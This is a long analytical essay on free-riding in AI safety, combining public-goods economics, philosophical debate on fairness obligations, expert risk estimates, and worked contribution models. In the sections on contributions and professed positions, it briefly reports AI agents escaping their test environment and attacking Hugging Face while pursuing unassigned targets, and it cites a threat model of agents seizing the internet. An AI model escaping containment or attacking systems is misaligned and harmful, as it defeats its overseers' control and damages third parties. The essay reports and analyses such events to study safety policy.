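# How differing beliefs about catastrophic AI risk lead to free-riding on safety

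## Collective safety and the range of risk estimates

An actor free-rides on AI safety when it benefits from the protection of other actors' safety work while contributing less than its share. The actors are mainly the companies that build the most capable AI systems and the governments that regulate them or compete through them. Many people inside these companies say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Others think the danger is remote, or that no one can usefully estimate its probability.

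A catastrophe of that size would harm everybody, whoever caused it, so work that prevents it protects everybody, but the cost falls on those who do the work. An actor with a low risk estimate (the probability it gives to an AI catastrophe, over a stated period and with a stated definition) has little reason to contribute, and it gets the same protection as the actors that do.

### Safety as a public good

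Economists call a good public when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues contrast public goods with three other kinds. An oil reserve is a private good. A satellite network is a club good, because its owner can exclude outsiders but members don't use it up. Ocean fish are a common good, because anyone can catch them but they can run out. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are public goods, and the researchers suggest that protection against the harms of advanced AI may be one too.

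Markets supply too little of a public good. A company that spends on safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to strangers and to rivals who paid nothing. Each actor can see this and holds back, so total spending falls below the level that would serve them all. Blomquist and colleagues note an exception: an actor with enough resources and enough at stake may provide the good even if no one else does. A great power could, for example, enforce safety standards for its own reasons and protect other countries in the process.

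Global public goods differ in how many actors must contribute. The economist Scott Barrett sorts them by whose effort determines the supply, and the research group AI Impacts (2016) applied his scheme to AI. Asteroid defence depends on the single best effort, because one country can deflect an asteroid for everyone. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the smallest contribution determines the outcome. Nuclear non-proliferation needs mutual restraint.

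AI Impacts treated technical research on controlling AI as a single-best-effort good, and the decision not to seize AI's benefits for one country as mutual restraint. It had government-led development in mind, whereas companies lead today. The distinction is still useful because one laboratory can solve a research problem for all the others, but it achieves much less by slowing down if its rivals don't slow down too.

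### What developers and governments can contribute

A collective safety contribution is anything costly that an actor does and that lowers catastrophic risk for all. Developers can contribute in four main ways:

- They can publish safety research that rivals are free to use. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with five co-authors before Anthropic existed.
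- They can admit outside testers. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded in November that AI development there was running, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping.
- They can open their accidents to investigation. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited METR and the research group Redwood Research to investigate, as the Czech site SMARTmania recounts in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.
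- They can delay or forgo products. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account.

Governments have other means:

- They can set up channels for warnings. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
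- They can press companies to accept outside scrutiny. Amodei credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with advocating something close to his own proposal, under which outside evaluators work inside each company.
- They can organise testing across borders. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has announced cooperation with international partners on model evaluation, early warning and safety, according to the Ukrainian site IRTAFAX, in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. That is an announcement, and the testing itself is still to come.

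Some contributions to safety not only cost money but may also help competitors. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety knowledge and capability knowledge often come together, so an actor that shares one may give away the other. For example, Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published report on METR's work there, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Outsiders therefore received METR's conclusion without most of the data they would need to check it.

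### Why the estimate matters

Suppose an actor considers a contribution purely in its own interest. The contribution is worth:

probability of catastrophe × loss the actor would suffer × share of the risk the contribution removes

The actor's valuation of removing the risk entirely is the probability times the loss. The actor pays if this valuation exceeds the cost.

Whether a government funds a safety measure can depend on its estimate of the risk. Suppose a government expects that a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion, and a $500 million testing programme would remove 1% of the risk. If it estimates the risk at 1%, the programme is worth $100 million to it and it declines, but if it estimates the risk at 10%, the programme is worth $1 billion and it pays.

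Now suppose ten governments each have $1 trillion to lose and each estimate the risk at 1%. Together they value the programme at $1 billion, twice its cost, but none of them will pay for it alone. Free-riding can therefore arise among actors who agree completely about the danger. A belief gap, meaning a difference between the risk estimates of actors who share the same danger, adds another obstacle, because the actors then disagree about whether the joint programme is worth having. The calculation is a simplification, and it fits extinction least well, because no one can sensibly put a price on that loss.

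Four different reasons can lead an actor to contribute little.

| Reason | Risk estimate | What keeps the contribution low | What might raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | Low | The danger seems too unlikely to justify the cost | Evidence of danger |
| Reliance on others | High | The actor expects others to pay | Making others' contributions depend on its own |
| Fear of falling behind | Any, including high | Caution would hand ground to a rival | Proof that the rival is also holding back |
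| Little concern for the loss | Any | The actor gives little weight to the harm, or to the people who would suffer it | Liability or penalties |

The four reasons can look identical from outside, because in each case an actor spends little on safety and releases its systems quickly. But they call for different remedies. More evidence of danger would do little to change the behavior of an actor that already holds a high estimate of the risk and fears its rival. An actor can also have several of these reasons at once, and has an interest in citing the most respectable one. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says that companies overstate how much the problem is purely one of coordination and that they could stop unilaterally. If he is right, fear of rivals explains less of the industry's conduct than companies suggest.

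### Professed positions in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories publicly endorsed some form of slower development. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could pursue targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

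He proposed three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators with access like that of employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who leads xAI, backed Amodei but said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta doubted that the industry needed a slowdown. Support for slower development does not reveal how high someone thinks the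 risk is, because someone who puts it at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both agree to embedded evaluators, which cost a large company little compared with delaying a product.

In his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that good choices can make it "very small". Though seriously concerned about the danger, he also called a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears falling behind authoritarian states.

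Some prominent sceptics object to the estimates themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that its two writers reposted in October 2026, argues that people trust a probability because they assume a tested method lies behind it. The writers contend that no such method exists for extinction through AI, so the figures are guesses that look like measurements. They add that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and that a guess does not provide one. This argument gives no reason to think that the true risk is low, but it does give a government a reason not to act on somebody else's high estimate.

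Governments disagreed more than the laboratory heads did. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter commentary by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Von der Leyen backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models. As reported, these remarks concern pace and rivalry, and none includes a probability of catastrophe. Trump's remark is consistent with believing that the danger is slight, or that it is grave but a Chinese victory would be worse.

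Public opinion was less divided than government policy. Public First polled more than two thousand people in each of six countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States) for Politico from 13 to 15 September. IRTAFAX reports that 45% to 51% of respondents in each country favoured a pause in developing more powerful AI, while 31% to 40% wanted the work to continue. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% supported a pause, but almost half thought the United States should keep its position in AI even if that meant taking risks.

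### What experts estimate

The longest-running evidence on experts' beliefs is a survey that AI Impacts has repeated since 2016. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered its general question, which was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

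AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited in error. It reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general question. Across all three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, adds that a quarter of respondents put the figure at 1% or lower.

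The median estimate doubled in a year, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The respondents answered well before the events of 2026, and researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts drew its sample.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey's 2023 round because he thought many questions assumed the perspective of people who already feared extinction, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts assigns respondents at random to different versions of the question, and all three versions produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The result therefore holds across different phrasings, but this does not fully answer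 Dietterich's objection, since every version still asks about extinction or something close to it. In another study, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio notes. The two findings are compatible because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more from day to day about disinformation.

Published estimates from individual insiders go much higher. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list three, and SMARTmania reports a fourth, from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. All four concern human extinction.

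| Who | Time span | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Next decade | None stated | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | None stated | None stated | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

These figures cannot be compared directly with one another or with the survey. The survey counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and its general question sets no time limit. The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks the accuracy of experts' predictions, asked in spring 2026 about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to the Greek site Insider.gr, in *Bloomberg*. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance"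 of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. *Mother Jones* treats such a short timeline as an outlier even among the people who fear AI most.

Time spans also change when people repeat estimates. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger on "the next decade", but the summary at the top refers to "this decade", which would leave little more than three years.

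People who hardly disagree can give very different risk estimates if they assume different conditions. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 70% if nobody slows down and 3% if everybody does, and think a slowdown is 90% likely. Her overall estimate would be just under 10%, close to the survey median, although she shares Williams' view of what happens without restraint. If she ran a laboratory and relied on others to slow down, her moderate overall estimate would hide how heavily she was relying on them.

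## Whether a sincere sceptic is a free-rider

The laboratory head in that example believes in the danger and counts on others to reduce it. A sincere sceptic believes the risk is low and acts on that belief, without counting on anyone. A sceptical developer that skips outside testing doesn't think it gains anything from the testing its rivals pay for. To call it a free-rider, a critic has to show that it does gain from its rivals' efforts, and blaming it for free-riding also requires showing that it wrongs them by not contributing.

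If a catastrophe is possible and other companies' safety work makes it less likely, the sceptic is safer too, even without believing in the danger, just as a person who doubts that germs exist is safer when the neighbours get vaccinated. If there is no danger, nobody gains, and the worried companies have wasted their money. Nobody knows for certain which is true, so anyone who accuses a sceptic of free-riding is relying on their own risk estimate.

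*Moral Free Riding* (Cullity, 1995) distinguishes the economist's use of "free-rider" from the moral philosopher's. For an economist, a free-rider consumes a public good without paying for it, although the good is worth paying for. That describes the sceptic whenever the danger is real, but it implies no criticism and leaves open whether the sceptic does wrong. A shop that profits from a cartel's high prices without joining the cartel is also a free-rider in this sense, and it need not be doing anything unfair. Moral philosophers ask when failing to pay is unfair.

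Delton et al. (2013) found that people condemned those who opted out of producing a shared benefit, even those who did not exploit it. A sceptical company can therefore expect to be accused of free-riding whether or not it benefits from others' safety work.

### The argument from fairness

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Free Rider Problem*). John Rawls added that the institution must be just and that the person must have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. A sceptic has not voluntarily accepted protection from a danger it doesn't believe in, so Rawls's version would excuse the sceptic.

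Cullity drops the requirement of voluntary acceptance. Applied to AI developers, his argument runs as follows:

1. Some developers bear costs under a shared scheme, for example by admitting outside evaluators, and the scheme lowers the risk of catastrophe.
2. Another developer receives this protection and does not contribute.
3. The protection is worth more to that developer than its share of the cost.
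4. If everyone treated demands of this kind as binding, practically everyone would not end up worse off.
5. The developer is not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.
6. The developer therefore acts unfairly, because it depends on others' willingness to pay and refuses to pay itself.

A sincere sceptic rejects step 3. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (1987), the political theorist George Klosko offers a way to establish it without the sceptic's agreement. He calls a good presumptively beneficial if everyone needs it for an acceptable life, whatever else they want. Physical security is his main example. He argues that people have a duty to contribute to such a good if it is worth the effort of providing it and the scheme shares burdens and benefits fairly.

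Klosko imagines a small territory whose neighbours have declared that they will massacre its people. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service, and one of them would rather not serve. Klosko thinks this man is plainly a free-rider, although he never consented to the scheme. Protection from extinction seems at least as necessary as protection from an invading army. But nobody in Klosko's story doubts the danger, whereas the AI sceptic disputes that there is any.

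Klosko also limits the duty to schemes that have a reasonable chance of working. The people of ancient Melos faced an Athenian force they could not beat, and he thinks no individual citizen was obliged to join the defence. An AI developer might likewise accept that the danger is grave but refuse to join a pause because it expects its rivals to ignore it. If it is right about its rivals, it doesn't wrong anyone by refusing, but it still has a duty to do its share in measures that would work.

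Step 1 is also less certain for AI than for a territory with an army. Hart had in mind an enterprise whose rules tell each member what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but nobody has settled each company's fair share of safety work, so it is hard to prove that a particular company has fallen short.

### Nozick's objection and the replies

Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people cannot create debts by giving others benefits they did not ask for. In one of his examples, neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the area, and 364 people each run it for a day. Nozick thought a neighbour who had enjoyed the broadcasts had no obligation to give up a day when their turn came. In another example, a group throws books into people's houses and then demands payment. A sceptical developer can make the same complaint about a rival that spends heavily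 on safety and then expects others to match it. The sceptic's case looks even stronger than the neighbour's, because the neighbour enjoyed the broadcasts.

Klosko, who defends the fairness argument, replies that Nozick's examples persuade because people can do without broadcasts and clean streets, and that the intuition changes when the good is physical security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a village that needs a fence against tigers. The fence protects everyone or no one, so nobody can sell its protection only to the villagers who want it, the way a bookseller can sell books only to willing buyers.

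Cullity asks what would happen if everyone honoured demands of the same kind. He imagines elves who repair a stranger's shoes overnight and leave a bill. If people had to pay for every useful service they had not ordered, commerce would become hopelessly inefficient, so the stranger may refuse to pay. He contrasts this with a case in which fishermen agree to stop polluting their lake, but one keeps polluting it and says he never asked for cleaner water. If every fisherman had to make a fair sacrifice to save the catch, they would all be better off, so Cullity thinks the holdout acts unfairly.

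Cullity also argues that voluntary acceptance is not what makes free-riding unfair. The fare-dodger's fault is that she depends on other people's payments and refuses to make her own, and the fisherman does the same. Her fault cannot be that she intends to travel by bus, because every paying passenger intends that too. Nor can it be that she planned to travel without paying, because a fare-dodger may board meaning to pay, find no conductor and only then decide to keep the money.

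These replies work well against someone who knows that the good is valuable. The polluting fisherman accepts that healthy fish are good for him, whereas an AI sceptic is more like a fisherman who sincerely thinks the pollution is harmless. Several philosophers would not count such a person as a free-rider. According to Arneson (2011), A. John Simmons holds that free-riding deserves criticism only when the person is motivated to exploit those who cooperate. Isabella Trifan requires that a free-rider share the others' preference for getting the good without contributing, and a sceptic does not share it.

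Brown (2023) rejects Trifan's account and argues that free-riders grant themselves a privilege that they would deny to others. A sincere sceptic can answer this too, because it would willingly let every other company skip the safety work. Cullity anticipates this answer. He argues that the fisherman may sincerely prefer that nobody contributed, but that this preference is irrational because his livelihood depends on the fish. This argument works against an AI sceptic only if the sceptic's belief is unreasonable. Cullity describes free-riders as refusing to pay for goods that they realize, "or ought to realize", are worth paying for, so the dispute depends on whether the sceptic ought to realize that the safety work is worth paying for.

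### Three sceptical developers

Klosko's *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, which discusses people who say they don't want a public good, is relevant to a developer that examined the evidence and remained unconvinced. Such people lose nothing by refusing the good, because they receive it anyway, so Klosko excuses them from contributing only if their refusal is sincere and they can support it with strong arguments. One sign of sincerity is that they can explain how they would cope without the good.

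An AI sceptic passes that check easily because it expects no catastrophe, so it would cope exactly as it does now. The remaining question is how good its arguments are. Klosko's main example of an unreasonable belief is the denial of human-caused climate change, which contradicts almost all reputable experts. *Climate Change and Free Riding* (Vanderheiden 2016) adapts Hart's principle to argue that people who enjoy a stable climate owe a fair share of its upkeep. AI experts are much less united than climate experts, and a quarter of those in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 1% or lower. A developer that settles on 1% after careful study is within the range of informed opinion, and it does not wrong the others merely by contributing less than they would. It still owes what its own estimate justifies, which at 1% is well above zero.

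A developer that never looked has a much weaker defence. Klosko quotes Richard Arneson on a man who thinks national defence falls from heaven like manna. If his ignorance is negligent, Arneson writes, "his obligation stands". How much a company should investigate depends on what it builds. A company that trains the most capable agents has test results and accident records at hand, and after the attack on Hugging Face it can hardly claim that it had no reason to read them. A small firm that adds someone else's model to its accounting software has less reason to look. Even so, innocent ignorance may remove the blame without removing the debt. In one of Cullity's examples, a visitor from a country where shoppers taste food before buying does so at a British grocer's. Nobody should blame him, but the shopkeeper can still ask for the money. (Companies that avoid information on purpose are a different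 problem.)

The third developer would gain from others' safety work even if its low estimate were right, because that work makes customers trust AI products in general. Suppose this trust is worth $500 million a year to the company, and its fair share of the industry's testing would cost $100 million. After paying its share, it would still be $400 million better off than without the testing, even if the chance of catastrophe were zero. Juvshik points out in *AI Has a 'Free Rider' Problem* that companies that carry on while others pause eventually share the benefits of safer and more transparent development.

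Whether the company owes anything for this gain depends on what the testing was for. Cullity counts only the benefits that the contributors were aiming at. If the polluting fisherman finds treasure inside one of the newly healthy fish, he owes the others nothing for it. If rivals tested their systems only to prevent a catastrophe, the company's extra sales are a similar windfall. But if they set up the testing partly to win the public's confidence, the company is benefiting from something they worked for. If it also advertises that its industry is well tested, it has accepted the benefit voluntarily, and even Rawls's stricter conditions could be met. The company can therefore be a free-rider even though it is sincere, and even if it is right about the danger.

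### The charge against worried actors

Sceptics can accuse the worried actors of unfairness in return. If the sceptics are right, slower development delays new medicines and reduces incomes for nothing, and the worried actors have imposed these losses on everyone, including many who never wanted the protection.

This charge applies when worried actors ask governments to bind everyone. It does not apply when a laboratory publishes safety research or admits evaluators to its own offices, because the laboratory spends its own money and leaves the sceptic free to carry on. Cullity does not let contributors use force themselves, because practically everyone would be worse off if every group enforced its own complaints of unfairness. In the tiger example, the villagers could build the fence without the man who refuses and think less of him. Cullity does accept that a coercive scheme, such as a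 state's laws, may fairly compel people who benefit from it, provided that it meets the same conditions as a voluntary one. One condition is that taking part leaves the person better off overall, and a sincere sceptic denies that it does.

Supporters of compulsion have to show that the good is worth everything people give up for it, including freedom and other uses of the resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that when people disagree deeply about which goods are worthwhile, they should settle the matter democratically, with limits on what a majority may take from a minority. This is hard to do for AI because no electorate includes everyone who would bear the danger or the burden of avoiding it.

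Some complaints about safety rules have nothing to do with risk estimates. Cullity holds that the members of a scheme must justify the burdens it places on others or compensate them. If cleaning the lake for the fish made the water unsafe for a fisherman's family to drink, he would have a fair complaint. A small developer could similarly object to testing rules that only the largest companies can afford, even if it thought the danger was great. Cullity would accept this objection as an excuse only if the company was refusing to comply as a way of raising it. A company that skipped the tests to save money and mentioned fairness afterwards would not be excused.

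### When others would pay for the sceptic's mistake

The fairness argument treats the sceptic as someone who receives protection, but a developer can also create the danger. Safety measures include restraints on a developer's own conduct, such as holding back an untested system, as well as contributions to others, such as publishing safety research. If a sceptical company releases a dangerous system, the people it harms have grounds to complain even if the company never benefited from anyone else's safety work. They would have grounds to complain even if every developer had been equally careless and there were no contributions to free-ride on.

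Klosko allows that a sincere pacifist may have no duty to support national defence if he is willing to face the consequences of going without it. A sceptical AI developer differs because, if it is mistaken, it can accept the consequences only for itself, not for everyone else.

John Stuart Mill held that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Under that principle, a company is free to hold its own opinion about AI, but rules may restrict conduct that endangers other people. Nearly everything people do carries some small risk to others, so the possibility of harm is not enough to justify a rule. A reasonable sceptic has a duty to take precautions when the harm would be grave and irreversible, informed people disagree about how likely it is, and the precautions are a small burden compared with what other people could lose.

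A company can think a catastrophe very unlikely and still have a duty to test for it. Suppose a company worth $100 billion puts the risk of catastrophe from its new system at 0.1%, and a $500 million test would remove a tenth of that risk. If the company counts only its own loss, the test is worth $10 million, so it declines. If a catastrophe would cost everyone together $100 trillion, the test is worth $10 billion. Counting everyone's losses, the company would have to put the risk below 0.005%, or one in 20,000, before the test cost more than it was worth.

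This arithmetic could justify almost any sacrifice if people were free to make up a tiny probability of an enormous loss, so the figure needs some evidence behind it, such as failures in testing or serious disagreement among experts. Those who think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction through AI would also reject the 0.1%. But a developer that takes this view has no grounds for assuming the risk is low, so it cannot use the lack of a reliable figure as a reason to skip the test.

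### Evidence or incentives

New evidence, such as a test in which a model escapes its controls, may change a sincere sceptic's mind, whereas an actor that accepts the risk but relies on others to reduce it needs an incentive to contribute. Juvshik recommends enforceable rules backed by large fines, on the assumption that everyone has an interest in careful AI research. Fines could also make a sceptic comply without changing its mind, but compelling it needs further justification.

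A safety label reserved for companies that contribute would be a milder incentive. Companies that didn't contribute could lose the public's trust, which is part of the benefit they now share. Klosko observes that people usually give something up when they refuse a good that its providers can withhold, so such refusals are usually sincere. A developer that had been profiting from its rivals' reputation would have to contribute or risk losing customers, while a sceptic whose customers didn't care about the label could do without it.

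## How much each actor contributes when estimates differ

How much safety work a developer's risk estimate justifies depends partly on what other actors already do. If its rivals have removed most of the danger, another test reduces the risk only slightly, and a developer with a low estimate may have no reason to pay for one. Economists analyse such decisions with a model of voluntary contributions, in which nobody can force anyone to pay and each actor considers what the others give.

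### The voluntary-contribution model

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) set out the standard model in *On the private provision of public goods*. Each person divides their wealth between private spending and a gift to a public good, and everyone benefits from the total. The economists show that, under very weak assumptions, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, which is a set of gifts where nobody would want to change their own gift given what the others give.

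Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the model and show that if everyone has the same tastes, people give away all their wealth above a certain threshold, and anyone below it gives nothing. Suppose the threshold is $10 million. Someone with $12 million gives $2 million, and someone with $15 million gives $5 million. If a government moves $1 million from the richer donor to the poorer one, the richer gives $4 million and the poorer $3 million, so the total is still $7 million. This neutrality result holds as long as every donor can still afford the same private spending as before. By the same logic, moving money between two laboratories that both pay for safety research out of their own funds would not change the total amount they do.

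In larger groups, total contributions are higher and each person receives more without contributing, so the threshold for giving is higher too. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the group grows, and Faias and colleagues add that only the richest still give.

Andreoni doubted the model because it does not fit even the broadest facts about charity. He concluded that a realistic model must include motives for giving other than the wish to see the good provided. AI companies have such motives too, since safety work can win customers, attract staff and reassure regulators. The model is therefore most useful for working out what actors would do if protection from the danger were their only reason to contribute.

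### Two actors who share a danger

The givers in that model differ in wealth, but actors who face an AI catastrophe also differ in how likely they think it is. In an invented example that leaves wealth out, A and B would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. A puts the risk at 8% and B at 2%, so removing it entirely is worth 8 to A and 2 to B.

Both actors can put effort into safety, and each unit of effort lowers the provider's payoff by 1. If their total effort is G, a fraction e^(-G) of the risk remains. The first unit therefore removes about 63% of the risk, the second removes about 63% of what is left, and so on.

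A keeps adding effort as long as a little more of it reduces A's expected loss by more than it costs. A stops when:

8 × e^(-G) = 1, so G = ln 8, or about 2.08

B would stop contributing when 2 × e^(-G) = 1, at G = ln 2, or about 0.69. A's effort is already well past that point, so B contributes nothing. Moving first would not lead B to contribute either. If B offered 0.69, A would add only the remaining 1.39, and B could then withdraw its share and let A make up the difference.

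When only A contributes, 12.5% of the original risk remains. A has spent 2.08 and still expects to lose 1, compared with 8 if nobody had acted. B has spent nothing and expects to lose 0.25. If B had faced the danger alone, it would have spent 0.69 and expected to lose 1. By its own estimate, having a more worried actor alongside it saves B about 1.44 in spending and expected losses combined.

If the two actors decided jointly, they would value removing the risk at a combined 10, so they would keep contributing until 10 × e^(-G) = 1. That gives G = ln 10, or about 2.30, and leaves 10% of the risk. The shortfall when they decide separately is small because A accounts for most of the combined valuation and acts on it.

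The shortfall is much larger with many sceptics. Suppose A shares the danger with a hundred actors like B. Together they value removing the risk at 208, and a joint decision would leave about 0.5% of it. But none of the hundred has a reason to contribute, so A still provides ln 8 and 12.5% of the risk remains.

Forcing B to contribute may not help either. If a law makes B spend 0.5 on safety, A cuts its own spending from 2.08 to 1.58 and the total stays the same. The law would shift some of the cost to B, but it would reduce the risk only if it made B spend more than 2.08 or also stopped A from cutting back.

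### What happens when the estimates converge

Suppose A and B discuss the evidence and both settle on 5%. Each now values removing the risk at 5, so neither wants to raise G above ln 5, or about 1.61. This leaves 20% of the risk, up from 12.5%. The best joint decision is still to leave 10%, because their joint valuation is still 10, but A now wants to contribute less. If A's original 8% was correct, the remaining chance of catastrophe has risen from 1% to 1.6%.

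If the evidence persuades B to accept A's estimate of 8%, total provision does not change, because both now want to stop at ln 8. They can divide that total in any way, and B may now agree to provide half. But the best total for the two together rises to ln 16, which would leave 6.25% of the risk. So although they agree about the danger, they still leave twice as much risk as they would if they decided together.

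In this example, the highest valuation alone determines the total. If A's estimate rose to 12%, the remaining risk would fall to about 8%, whereas B's estimate has no effect until it passes A's. A valuation also depends on the size of the loss, so the actor with the higher risk estimate isn't always the one who contributes. If B would lose 500 in a catastrophe instead of 100, B would value removing the risk at 10 even with an estimate of 2%. B would then provide ln 10 alone, and A would free-ride.

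### Convergence among actors who all contribute

If each unit of safety work costs the same, A can easily do all of it. In practice, additional safety work usually gets harder to obtain, for example because a laboratory runs out of experienced evaluators. Suppose instead that effort g costs an actor g²/2. The first bit of effort then costs almost nothing and each further bit costs more, so even B finds it worthwhile to do a little.

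A contributes 8 × e^(-G), about 1.40, and B contributes 2 × e^(-G), about 0.35. Adding the two gives G = 10 × e^(-G), so G is about 1.75 and 17.5% of the risk remains. G depends only on the sum of the valuations, so if both actors move to 5%, each contributes 0.87 and the total is unchanged. Total spending falls from 1.04 to 0.76, because B's first units of effort cost less than the last units of A's effort that they replace. In this version, persuading B to accept 8% does reduce the danger, leaving 12.8% of the risk.

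Banerjee and Gravel (2019), in *Contribution to a Public Good under Subjective Uncertainty*, studied the question more generally, using a model in which people do not know which of two states of the world is true. Collective effort does a lot of good in one state and less in the other, and each person gives the first state a different probability. They call someone who gives it a high probability an optimist, because that person believes in the value of contributing. In their climate example, Al Gore is the optimist and Donald Trump the pessimist. These labels would be confusing for AI risk, where their optimist corresponds to the worried actor.

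They assume that the cost of effort does not depend on which state is true, or is lower in the favourable one, and that more effort always does at least as much good there. They then prove three results:

- Contributions follow beliefs. Nobody below a certain belief contributes, and above it a person with a stronger belief contributes strictly more.
- If some beliefs rise and none fall, the total never falls. It rises if at least one of the people whose belief rose was already contributing.
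- If two contributors move towards each other by equal amounts, the total rises, provided that the costs and benefits meet a further condition.

Where cost and benefit are separate, as in the example of A and B, the condition is that the cost of an extra unit of effort must rise by a growing margin. Because A does more, its cost of extra effort rises faster than B's, so a small drop in A's willingness to pay reduces its effort only slightly. An equal increase in B's willingness to pay adds more effort than A cuts.

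Banerjee and Gravel's 2019 paper gives this condition with the wrong sign. It requires the cost function to have a negative third derivative, which means that the cost of each extra unit rises by less and less. The 2018 draft of *Contribution to a public good under subjective uncertainty* requires a positive third derivative, and the example of A and B shows that the draft is right. The table gives the share of the original risk that remains under four cost functions. Figures can be compared only within a row.

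| Cost of effort g | Estimates of 8% and 2% | Both at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit costs the same: g | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Units become dearer by a shrinking margin: (2/3)g^1.5 | 16.3% | 18.4% |
| Units become dearer by a steady margin: g²/2 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Units become dearer by a growing margin: g³/3 | 17.2% | 16.4% |

Even when the condition holds, convergence helps only slightly in this example. With constant costs it does considerable harm, because B then contributes nothing. Banerjee and Gravel therefore restrict their result to pairs of active contributors. If discussion leaves the sceptic still unwilling to contribute, it only makes the other actor contribute less.

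Shorter accounts of the research omit this restriction. According to the paper's abstract, any convergence of beliefs around their mean increases provision. AMSE (2022), the economics school in Aix-Marseille where Banerjee worked, reports that groups whose members agree more closely are more likely to act for the public good. Neither claim holds for A and B when effort has a constant cost.

Banerjee and Gravel also show that an actor can lose by being persuaded out of scepticism. In their numerical example, two people each think the favourable state has a probability of one half, and each contributes about 1.75 out of 5. If one becomes completely sceptical, that person contributes 1.58 and the other 1.84. The sceptic ends up very slightly better off.

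The loss can be much larger for B. Suppose B accepts the 8% estimate and pays half the cost of A's programme, which is 1.04. A was already willing to pay for the whole programme, so B gets no extra protection for its money.

### Whether one contribution discourages another

In every version of the example, when one actor gives more, the other gives less. Nutz and Stebegg (2022), in *Climate change adaptation under heterogeneous beliefs*, found the same pattern in a model of firms that disagree about how much warming a tonne of carbon causes. Each firm chooses how much to produce and how clean a technology to use, and will later pay a carbon tax that grows with global warming. Firms that expect little warming reduce their emissions less, and the others respond by reducing theirs more.

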